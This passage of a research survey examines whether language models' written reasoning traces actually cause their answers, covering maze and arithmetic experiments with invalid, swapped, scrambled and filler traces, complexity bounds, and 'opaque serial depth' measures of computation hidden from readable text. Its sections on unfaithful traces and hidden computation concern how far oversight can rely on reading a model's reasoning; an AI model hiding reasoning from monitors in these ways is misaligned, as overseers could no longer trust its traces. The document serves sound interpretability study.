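| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,154 | 256 | 132 | 554 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 2,788 | 397 | 115 | 796 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,181 | 595 | 141 | 1,179 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 1,626 | 750 | 109 | 1,611 | 31.6% |

Length alone can't explain this decline, though it could explain the one in the mazes. If each operation had the same chance of going wrong at every problem size, going from 15 operations to 23 would make invalid traces only about one and a half times as common. But among right answers, the implied error rate per operation rises roughly fiftyfold, from about 0.03% to 1.6%. The model follows the rules less reliably on problems longer than those it trained on.

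On longer problems, a right answer is much weaker evidence of a valid trace, but correctness and validity remain strongly associated. Puduppully and colleagues describe the two as decoupling, which is a stronger claim than the counts support. At 23 operations, 68% of right answers came with a valid trace, compared with 6% of wrong answers. If we score correctness and validity as 0 or 1, the correlation between them is 0.59 at 15 operations, 0.69 at 20 and 0.62 at 23. It is lowest at 15 because the model makes so few mistakes there that a handful of odd cases have a large effect.

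The errors show how the model could still answer correctly. Of the 750 invalid traces that preceded right answers at 23 operations, 366 had a fault visible in the trace alone. Almost all of these failed to parse, and none contained a wrong equation. In one example, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined only a lowercase u. Every quantity in that problem was 0, so the slip did not change the answer.

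The other 384 passed every syntactic and arithmetic check and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In 377 of them, the first fault was a step that used the wrong inputs:

- In 234 cases, the step produced the same value as the correct one.
- In 119, the value was wrong, but the model later multiplied it by zero.
- In 20, a wrong value affected later steps, but the final answer came out right anyway.
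- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

One of the 20 is a problem about animals in national parks. The model calculated the number of animals in Amboseli as 15 when it should have been 6. In the problem, the number of zebra paddocks in the Serengeti is 5 more than that number, and the number of cheetah runs is 9 times the difference between the two. The difference is 5 whatever the number of animals is, so the model still got the right answer, 22.

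In all 377 cases, the error left the final result unchanged. A model that read its answer from the last line of such a trace would be right even though the checker rejects the trace, so these cases are poor evidence that the model found its answers by some other means. Luck may also account for some of the right answers, since a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. At that rate, about 350 of the 2,361 responses with invalid traces would have been right, whereas 750 were.

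The exact percentages also depend on how well the model has learned the task. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations were right in every step, while Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and got 39.7%. Even if Ye and colleagues' model had answered every remaining problem correctly, only 23.2% of its right answers would have followed invalid traces, not 31.6%.

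The result is fairly stable within the newer study. A second run got 47.3% of answers right at 23 operations, compared with 58.0% in the first, but 68% of the right answers still had valid traces. Training for twice as long raised that share only to 71%.

### Trace length as a sign of effort

Researchers can also measure a trace's length, which doesn't require a checker. Many treat length as a sign of how hard a model is working. Kambhampati and colleagues point to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, which interpreted longer traces during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

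In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the Wilson-trained maze model. They defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations A* needs to solve it, which is proportional to the length of A*'s log. If the model adapts its effort to the problem, its traces should be longer on mazes where A*'s logs are longer.

Valmeekam and colleagues later reported the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order.

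| Mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.197 | 0.509 |
| Wilson (familiar) | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style (unfamiliar) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On familiar mazes, the model ranked the problems almost exactly as A* does. The lower Pearson correlation there may come from a few traces that were far too long, since outliers affect Pearson correlation much more than rank correlation. On Searchformer-style mazes, the relationship disappeared.

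Palod and colleagues also tested the model on 100 mazes with no obstacles except a border of walls four cells thick. It solved only 5 of them, and some of its traces reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a plan. In their example, the start is at (18,11) and the goal at (15,12), so the shortest plan takes four moves. A* solves it in 25 lines, or 125 tokens.

A* can be slow on these mazes, even though they look trivial to a person. In the example, it closes all eight cells of the rectangle between the start and the goal, because they all have the same f-value. A larger rectangle can therefore need a much longer log. But the open area has only 22 × 22 = 484 cells, and A* creates and closes each cell at most once, so its log can't exceed about 4,800 tokens. A trace of 32,000 tokens is far longer than A* could need.

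An empty maze is also very unfamiliar to this model, which had never seen an open space. It was trained on loop-free mazes, and these can't contain even a 2 × 2 block of free cells, because walking around the block would make a loop. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs. The failures on unfamiliar mazes support the claim that trace length doesn't reflect the computation needed. It is harder to establish that trace length reflects distance from the training data using a handful of maze types that differ in several ways at once.

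The good match on Wilson mazes is not independent evidence that the model adapts its effort, either, because a model that imitates A* accurately will write logs of about the right length, just as it will write valid ones. Length also doesn't identify the computation inside the network. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied the internal states of larger reasoning models as the models wrote. They found that longer traces mechanically change the statistics of those states, so researchers have to correct for length before comparing hard problems with easy ones.

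### From association to cause

In Valmeekam and colleagues' results on familiar mazes, trace validity reliably predicted whether the plan was correct. Under their checker's full set of rules, a valid trace guarantees a correct plan. After an invalid trace, the Wilson-trained model's plan was correct only about one time in twelve (1.8 out of 21.9), and the Searchformer-style model's plan about one time in five. These results contradict their conclusion that validity is "not a reliable predictor of solution correctness", and their description of a pronounced lack of correlation between valid traces and correct plans.

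Part of this strong association comes from the mismatch rule, which automatically counts some traces as invalid when the plan is wrong. But the rule can't explain why 97.7% of correct plans followed valid traces. The description fits Drunkard's Walk mazes better, where both the early Wilson-trained model and Qwen3-8B mostly reached correct plans after invalid traces.

Even the weaker version of the result matters to someone who wants to read traces as records of a method. On long iGSM problems, a reader who assumed that the steps before a right answer were sound would be wrong nearly a third of the time. In about half of those cases, the reader could find the fault only by going back to the problem.

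The counts don't show whether the trace caused the answer, and they can mislead about this in both directions. In the 3 × 3 maze, for example, one extra line that opens the wall cell makes an otherwise perfect trace invalid. The trace still contains the correct route, and the model may well have copied its plan from there. This response counts as a right answer after an invalid trace, even though the answer could depend entirely on the trace.

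A valid trace can also have no effect on the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) sorts responses to synthetic arithmetic problems by whether the reasoning step and the solution are correct, and cautions that even a consistent chain may be an explanation after the fact. It describes two extremes, perfect step-by-step reasoning, in which the solution depends only on the intermediate expression the model has written, and perfect skip-step reasoning, in which the solution depends only on the original problem.

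Two models, one of each type, could solve every problem and write every intermediate expression correctly. All their responses would then fall in the table's cell for valid traces with right answers. Distinguishing the models would require an edit like the change from 24 to 34 in the pen problem.

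## Taking the trace away or replacing it with filler

Researchers need a baseline in which the model answers without a trace, because it helps them interpret the effects of editing a trace. If someone changes a number in the trace for a simple problem and the answer stays the same, the model may have solved the problem from the question alone. We can infer little from this about harder problems, which the model may be unable to solve that way.

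A trace-trained model has not been trained to answer directly, so a fairer baseline is a separate model trained on solutions without traces. But the two models have different weights, so the baseline's score only estimates what the trace-trained model could do without its trace.

### Solution-only models on mazes and arithmetic

Valmeekam and colleagues trained a solution-only model on 500,000 Wilson mazes and tested it on all five kinds of maze.

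| Test mazes | Solution-only model | Trace-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The solution-only model can still do some computation as it writes, because a plan is a long series of moves. But at the first junction of a loop-free maze, it has to pick the branch that leads to the goal before it has written much. A trace lets the model search before it picks a branch.

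An iGSM answer is a single number below 23, so there is almost no room to compute while writing it. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on iGSM answers alone. It got 87.6% of the in-distribution problems right, against 100% for the trace-trained model. The gap looks modest because about 72% of these problems have seven operations or fewer. It widens quickly with difficulty:

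| Operations | Solution-only model | Trace-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 84.6% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 100.0% |
| 12 | 40.9% | 100.0% |
| 15 | 24.7% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 18.0% | 83.3% |

On problems with four operations, we can't determine from accuracy whether the trace-trained model uses its trace. At 15 operations, it leads the solution-only model by 74 points, a gap that needs explaining. By 20 operations, the solution-only model is barely more accurate than always answering 0, which would be right 15% of the time.

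### Deleting the words and keeping the numbers

Researchers can also remove part of a trace to find out which part helps. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on multi-digit multiplication and on grid sums. In a grid sum, the model has to find the largest total along a path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. For example:

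```
1 3 5
4 1 6
```

The standard method finds the best total for each cell by adding the cell's number to the larger of the totals above it and to its left. The totals are 1, 4 and 9 in the top row and 5, 6 and 15 in the bottom row, so the answer is 15. A trace for this problem records those six totals.

The model almost always multiplied correctly with traces, but without them it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit problems and failed completely on larger numbers. The same pattern appeared in grid sums as the grids grew.

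Zhu and colleagues then deleted every token that was neither a number nor a symbol, such as the word "carry", and trained on what was left. Accuracy on multiplication barely fell, and in some cases it rose, so the explanatory words were not necessary for learning the task. But this experiment, like the solution-only comparison, involved training a new model, so a model trained on full traces might still use those words.

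The intermediate numbers did not have to be written as ordinary text, either. When the researchers packed each one into a single vector, multiplication accuracy barely changed, although accuracy on 4 × 5 grid sums fell by 9%. The failure was clearer when they merged neighboring totals in 5 × 5 grids, so that the network sometimes had to do three compare-and-add operations between consecutive trace tokens instead of one. It could still compute one- or two-digit totals, but almost never larger ones. This model seems limited in how much work it can do between tokens.

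### Why writing adds serial steps

As Nye and colleagues pointed out, a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates all positions at once, using the output of the layer below, so a 12-layer network that answers immediately can perform only 12 sequential steps, one per layer. Each token it writes before answering allows up to 12 more, because the token comes out of the top layer and goes back in at the bottom. A 100-token trace therefore allows about 1,200 sequential steps.

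Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups many times. A model with a trace can write down the ball's position after each shuffle, so each step needs only the last position and the next shuffle. A model without a trace has to combine all the shuffles inside its layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,000 take ten, but a long enough list will need more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform.

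According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a trace inside the complexity class TC⁰. This is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length. The gates may include ones that take a majority vote.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a trace adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the problems that transformers can solve with a trace of t(n) tokens, and TIME(t(n)) the problems that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Then

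TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where the right-hand bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left half holds because a suitable transformer can simulate one step of the machine per token. The effect depends on the length of the trace:

- With about log n tokens, a transformer gains little. It can solve only problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory.
- With about n tokens, it can simulate any finite-state machine, including one that tracks the cups.
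- With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With T trace tokens, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. In their experiments, traces greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations (the general form of the cup problem), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. The gains were largest for networks with few layers.

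### What the theorems leave open

Most of these separations rest on unproved assumptions. Simulating finite-state machines is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log n. Complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ but have not proved it, so an undiscovered shallow method for the cups could exist. Merrill and Sabharwal make similar assumptions for graph search and systems of linear equations.

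One case needs no such assumption. Li and colleagues show that if a transformer stores each number in a constant number of bits, then without a trace it can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is like TC⁰ but without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, which a transformer with a trace can do.

None of these theorems assumes that P differs from NP, or that logic puzzles such as satisfiability take exponential time, so progress on those questions doesn't affect the theorems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026) still starts from Merrill and Sabharwal's time bounds.

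The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't show that a 30 × 30 maze requires a trace. The number of such mazes is finite, so a shallow circuit could in principle look up each answer in an enormous table. Mazes are also easier to search in theory than Merrill and Sabharwal's graph-search example, because moves in a maze are reversible and the links in their example are one-way. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

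### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a measure called opaque serial depth for networks of a particular size. It is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can perform without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. An elementary operation combines two numbers or applies a function to one. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time.

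The paper's worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four, because each unit also adds four products, and the output takes three. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens adds only 20 steps. The bound would be far higher for a model that fed its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens, because each pass would add the model's full depth again.

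Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, hidden size d and sequence length S:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The iGSM models have 12 layers and a hidden size of 768. If we assume a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. This is much larger than 15, but most of the 804 steps go into adding up products inside the layers, so they can't be compared directly with operations in a word problem. The figure doesn't explain why the solution-only model fails at 15 operations.

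The measure is more useful for comparing architectures. Among open-source models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They calculate that even fairly small models that reason in internal states could far exceed this. They count a written token as a break in the chain even if training has made the trace unreadable. A low depth therefore means that long computations must pass through the text, but the text may not describe them in a way a reader would understand.

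### Filler and pause tokens

A trace gives the network both extra positions to compute in and content to use. To separate their effects, researchers replace the trace with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The dots are the same for every problem, so they carry no results from the top layer back to the bottom. The network can process them all at once, so they add parallel computation without lengthening the chain of serial steps.

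In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a finished model's reasoning trace with dots and found that the dots did not provide the same benefit, but the model had never learned to use them. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues trained models with a special pause token and found gains when they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning, although the best number of pauses varied by task. They argue that pauses can help when a task needs more independent operations than the input has tokens.

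Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested filler on specially built tasks, including 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples, and a network can check them all at once if it has enough positions to work in. On these tasks, transformers failed without filler but could learn to answer perfectly with it. Filler did not reproduce the work of ordinary traces, in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

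Later theoretical results support this division. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise describes pauses as making computation wider and written traces as making it deeper.

In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) ran a newer filler test on networks with about a million parameters. One task is to find the most deeply nested bracket in a string and give the opening brackets that lead to it. For `([]{()})`, the answer is `({(`. The trace removes one shallow branch at a time, in this case `[]`, until only the deepest path remains. The researchers trained the networks on some nesting depths and tested them on others.

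| Depths held out for testing | Trace | Dots | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.4% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| Middle | 98.0% | 4.3% | 80.5% |
| High | 66.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Low | 21.6% | 0.0% | 39.6% |

The extra tokens alone don't produce the trace's advantage. But the model did much worse with dots than with no trace at all, so the dots must have interfered in some way, perhaps because the model had trouble writing the right number of them. This makes the test a poor estimate of how much the extra positions contribute by themselves.

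The models without traces were almost perfect on depths they had trained on, so they had the capacity to solve the task. In this experiment, traces mainly helped the models generalize, and this advantage disappeared when the test strings were shallower than the training strings.

### When traces hurt

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found that for some logic problems, traces helped less when there were many steps, the reverse of what the theory might suggest. They created more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that a program can check. They fine-tuned pretrained models from three families either to write a proof and then say whether the statement was true, or to answer immediately. They trained the models on the shorter proofs in each set and tested them on longer ones.

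Two of the sets were broad, with widely varied statements and mostly short proofs, and models that wrote proofs usually did better on them. The other two were narrow. In one, the model only has to check whether a given proposition appears in a list. The other, which has the longest proofs, asks whether pigeons can each have their own hole when each pigeon may use only some of the holes. Models that answered directly did better on the narrow sets, by as much as 50 percentage points on the pigeon problems.

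This is consistent with the theorems, because an answer that needs a long proof can sometimes be found by a shorter method. A transformer can compare one proposition with every item in a list at the same time. The pigeon problem amounts to matching pigeons with holes, which fast algorithms can do even when the logical proof is enormous. A true-or-false answer also leaves more room for shortcuts than a maze plan does.

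Models often failed to finish long traces. Tong and colleagues found that models with traces generally made fewer ordinary mistakes, but unfinished proofs became a serious source of failure.

The researchers reproduced the pattern in a simpler task with a one-layer transformer. The symbols form B separate chains of equal length, and the model has to say whether one symbol leads to another. It trains on pairs close together and is tested on pairs farther apart. As the number of chains grew, the accuracy of direct answers fell in proportion to 1/B², while accuracy with traces stayed the same. Longer chains favored direct answers. Making the network four times as wide let it learn chains four times as long without traces, but only twice as long with them. The researchers attribute this to the relevant symbol becoming harder to pick out as the trace grows.

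### Choosing problems for a causal test

A problem can therefore have a long reference trace without needing one. It is better to choose problems on which the solution-only model fails and the trace-trained model succeeds. In iGSM, problems with 13 to 15 operations qualify. The solution-only model gets 20% to 25% of them right, not far above the 15% for always answering 0, while the trace-trained model gets at least 98%. An edit to the trace that leaves the answer unchanged is more surprising on these problems than on one with four operations.

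A solution-only model may fail because the task is hard to learn without traces, even if the network is capable of solving it. This is a concern for Wilson mazes, because the larger pretrained Qwen3-8B solves 99.7% of them after fine-tuning without traces. The trace-trained model may also have learned from its training traces to compute intermediate results internally, in which case it could beat the solution-only model without needing the trace it writes.

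## Training models on traces that are wrong for the problem

Instead of removing the trace, researchers can train a model to write a full, well-formed trace unrelated to the problem. If traces raise accuracy because their steps help solve the problem, writing an unrelated trace should not make the model more accurate.

### Swapping traces between mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues kept each training maze with its correct plan but randomly shuffled the A* logs among the mazes. For example, a maze that starts at (0,0) might come with a log that starts at (17,4), goes around walls in other places and ends at another goal, followed by the correct plan for the original maze. Each log still correctly records an A* search, but of a different maze.

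They made one swapped training set from their 500,000 Wilson mazes and another from their 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes, and trained a model from scratch on each. The table gives the share of correct plans.

| Test mazes | Wilson-trained, correct traces | Wilson-trained, swapped traces | Searchformer-style, correct traces | Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
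| Kruskal | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

Neither model trained on swapped traces wrote any valid traces. But the Wilson-trained model did about as well on Wilson mazes as the model trained on correct traces, and far better than the solution-only model, which scored 10.0%. On Searchformer-style mazes, the model trained on swapped traces beat the one trained on correct traces by 33 percentage points. Valmeekam and colleagues report no solution-only model for these mazes, so we don't know how much either kind of trace helped.

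The Searchformer-style result held up when repeated. With different starting weights, the swapped model scored 86.8% on familiar mazes, compared with 64.9% for the normal model, and it again did better on all five kinds of maze. Permuting the logs in a different way gave 86.4%. No repeat runs are reported for the Wilson models. Their 3.4-point gap is smaller than the 8.7-point difference between the two runs of the normal Searchformer-style model, so the Wilson comparison is best read as a tie.

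The checker usually rejects a swapped trace at once, because the log begins by closing a cell that isn't the start of the given maze. In about a third of cases, the first error is a reference to a cell that is a wall in that maze. Swapped models make far fewer parsing errors than normal models, with errors in 10.1% of responses against 35.8% for the Wilson-trained pair and 4.5% against 31.1% for the Searchformer-style pair. A normal model's log has to fit the maze and may become malformed when the maze is unfamiliar, whereas a swapped model can write the same sort of log for any maze. This may explain part of the swapped model's lead on Drunkard's Walk.

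### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces, then recovered as the share approached 100%, where it matched or exceeded the accuracy of a model trained only on correct traces. The table covers the middle of this U-shaped curve, and its last two columns contain products of the reported figures.

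| Swapped share | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans | Correct plan, valid trace | Correct plan, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% | 84.9% | 54.9% | 9.8% |
| One half | 61.8% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 11.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% | 30.3% | 18.2% | 41.8% |

They conclude that the consistency of the traces matters, not their correctness. The last two columns suggest a more specific explanation. A model trained on a mixture may learn two ways to produce a plan, one that uses a log of the given maze and one that doesn't. It would then have fewer examples of each to learn from. With only 50,000 mazes in the set, that could lower accuracy.

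### Reinforcement learning on answers alone

Developers often train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

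Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze models, using groups of 16 responses and 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model already knew. The reward depended on the plan, so a correct plan earned the same reward after an invalid trace as after a valid one. These are the results for the two normal models on familiar mazes:

| Model | Stage | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
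|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson-trained | Before GRPO | 79.9% | 97.1% |
| | Midway | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| | End | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Before GRPO | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| | Midway | 82.4% | 65.3% |
| | End | 89.1% | 43.4% |

In the Searchformer-style model, the share of all responses that had a correct plan after an invalid trace rose from 10.6% to 50.4%. The share with a correct plan after a valid trace rose from 45.6% to 53.8%, then fell to 38.7%. In the Wilson-trained model, trace validity held steady or rose slightly. Training on answers alone therefore does nothing to keep traces valid, though it doesn't always make them less valid.

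Across all five kinds of maze, the share of the Searchformer-style model's responses whose first error was closing an unopened cell rose from 18.0% to 40.2%, while parsing errors fell from 31.1% to 21.7%. A log that lacks only some of its create lines may still contain a route for the model to copy. Checking how often these invalid logs contain the model's plan would test this.

GRPO also improved the accuracy of the models trained on swapped traces. On familiar mazes, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% for the Wilson-trained model and from 89.1% to 98.5% for the Searchformer-style one, though their traces remained invalid. Accuracy rose in every model trained on a mixture, but trace validity could rise or fall. On Wilson mazes, the share of correct plans with valid traces rose from 84.9% to 91.9% in the model with a quarter of its traces swapped and fell from 30.3% to 13.2% in the one with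 three quarters swapped.

### Swapped traces in arithmetic

The same experiment gave a different result on iGSM word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems paired with traces from other, independently generated problems. It answered 81.7% of in-distribution problems correctly, compared with 87.6% for the model trained without traces.

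Short problems raise the swapped model's average, as they do for the solution-only model. The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but 66.4% of those with eight and 19.9% of those with 15. On problems with 20 or more operations, it scored between 16% and 18%, about as well as a model that always answers 0.

A swapped trace usually has the wrong length for its problem, so Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on swapped traces with the right number of operations. That model did no better, scoring 81.4%. Second runs of both models gave similar results.

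The swapped model wrote the same trace, apart from the choice of letters, for two different problems. One asks how many bones a shark has, and the other asks how many animals live in a place called Newt Nook. In both traces, the model defined the ingredients of canned peas as 0, then the chicken wings in canned broth as 0, then the ingredients of canned broth as 0. It answered both problems correctly. The model always picked the most likely token. With that setting, a model that has learned that traces are unrelated to problems will tend to write much the same trace each time, which makes the trace close to a row of filler tokens.

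Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the iGSM results differ from the maze results because longer iGSM problems need more steps in sequence, whereas unfamiliar mazes change the layout inside a grid of fixed size. This fits the collapse beyond 15 operations, but it doesn't explain why swapped traces failed to help on familiar problems.

The amount of training data may matter here, since the iGSM models saw about 100 times as many different problems as the maze models. Perhaps the solution-only iGSM model had already learned most of what it could without traces, while the solution-only maze model had not.

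### Scrambling part of the trace

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged traces without replacing them. They shuffled together all the tokens from the opening sentences of each training trace and left the later sentences intact. In the salt marsh problem, the 30% setting scrambles the first two of the five sentences. The numbers 18 and 21 remain, but nothing indicates what they stand for. The third sentence, which begins with the manatee's salivary glands, is unchanged.

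| Sentences scrambled | All familiar problems | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 75% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The 10% setting did not lower accuracy, although it actually scrambled 21% of the tokens because the researchers always scrambled whole sentences. The 30% setting lowered accuracy by 24 points on problems with 15 operations and by 40 points on problems with 20. In the two most heavily scrambled settings, the models mostly failed to finish their responses to the longer problems.

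None of these models wrote a valid trace, which was inevitable because a scrambled block never parses. In the 10% setting, most of the trace is still a correct derivation. The first sentence must define a quantity that depends on no other. The network can probably work out one or two such steps internally, since even the solution-only model solves every four-operation problem.

At 15 operations, the model trained with 30% scrambling scored 50 points more than the solution-only model and 55 more than the swapped model. The intact sentences seem to help. The trace's content therefore matters a great deal on long iGSM problems, even if its opening can be removed.

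### Traces with unnecessary steps

A valid trace can also contain steps that the question doesn't require. Ye and colleagues found that their iGSM models nearly always computed only the necessary quantities, and took this as evidence that the models work out what they need before they start writing. But every training trace also contained only necessary steps, so the models might have learned this pattern from the traces.

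Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, in a random order that respected the dependencies. Problems with 15 operations contain an average of 2.66 unnecessary quantities, and this model computed an average of 2.45 of them. Its traces were minimal, meaning that they computed only the necessary quantities, 40.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. No unnecessary quantities appeared in 37.8% of the problems. When one in ten training traces was minimal, the model produced minimal traces 73.9% of the time.

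Training on traces that compute everything, instead of minimal traces, lowered accuracy on familiar problems, from 98.8% to 86.5% at 15 operations. But it raised accuracy at 23 operations from 58.0% to 68.7%, perhaps because the model had practiced with longer traces.

Another test used the same model but changed the question. In every training problem, the question is about the last quantity in the chain, the one on which nothing else depends, so a model could look selective just by computing toward the end of the chain. If the question in the salt marsh problem were instead about the number of a manatee's salivary glands, the correct trace would stop after three steps and would not need the organs of the manatee or the marsh.

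Puduppully and colleagues re-asked problems in this way and examined the traces with correct answers. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of these traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. For larger problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities the model computed were on the chain to the original question, compared with only 18% to 28% of those available. In the salt marsh problem, the model tends to go on to compute the marsh's organs but almost never computes the irrelevant walruses.

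Puduppully and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that minimality "fails" on re-asked questions. More than 90% of the right answers still came with minimal traces, so the model usually does take account of the question. The leftover steps show that some of a trace's minimality comes from the training data, so a reader can't assume from a minimal trace that the model selected its steps for the question asked.

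### A larger pretrained model

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze swap with Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned three copies of the model on 50,000 Wilson mazes, one copy with correct traces in English, one with swapped traces and one with no traces.

| Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Kruskal | 99.9% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
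| Depth-first | 99.3% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 53.4% | 38.1% | 61.5% |
| Searchformer-style | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

They describe these results as preliminary and largely consistent with their earlier ones. They point out that the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the original Qwen3-8B, which solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the model fine-tuned without traces improved just as much, so the swapped traces don't explain the improvement.

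On Wilson and Kruskal mazes, all three copies scored too close to perfect to tell apart. On depth-first mazes, correct traces gave an advantage of more than 20 points and swapped traces gave none. On Drunkard's Walk, the copy without traces did best. The swapped copy never beat the one trained on correct traces, and it beat the copy without traces only once, by five mazes in a thousand. This is the opposite of the main result from the small models and closer to the iGSM result.

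Qwen3-8B may have done so well without traces because its earlier training included mazes and it only needed to learn the answer format. That doesn't explain why correct traces helped on depth-first mazes when swapped ones didn't.

### Question answering and milder corruption

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a related experiment on questions about short texts. One text lists a man's employers with dates, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University. The trace first classifies the question (here, as one about something that happened "during" something else) and then quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make an incorrect trace, the researchers picked a wrong category and a wrong fact from the text, but kept the right answer.

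The experiments used three datasets: CoTemp (questions about events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries), and bAbI (simple reading puzzles). The table gives the share of correct answers after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Model | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
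| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.5% |

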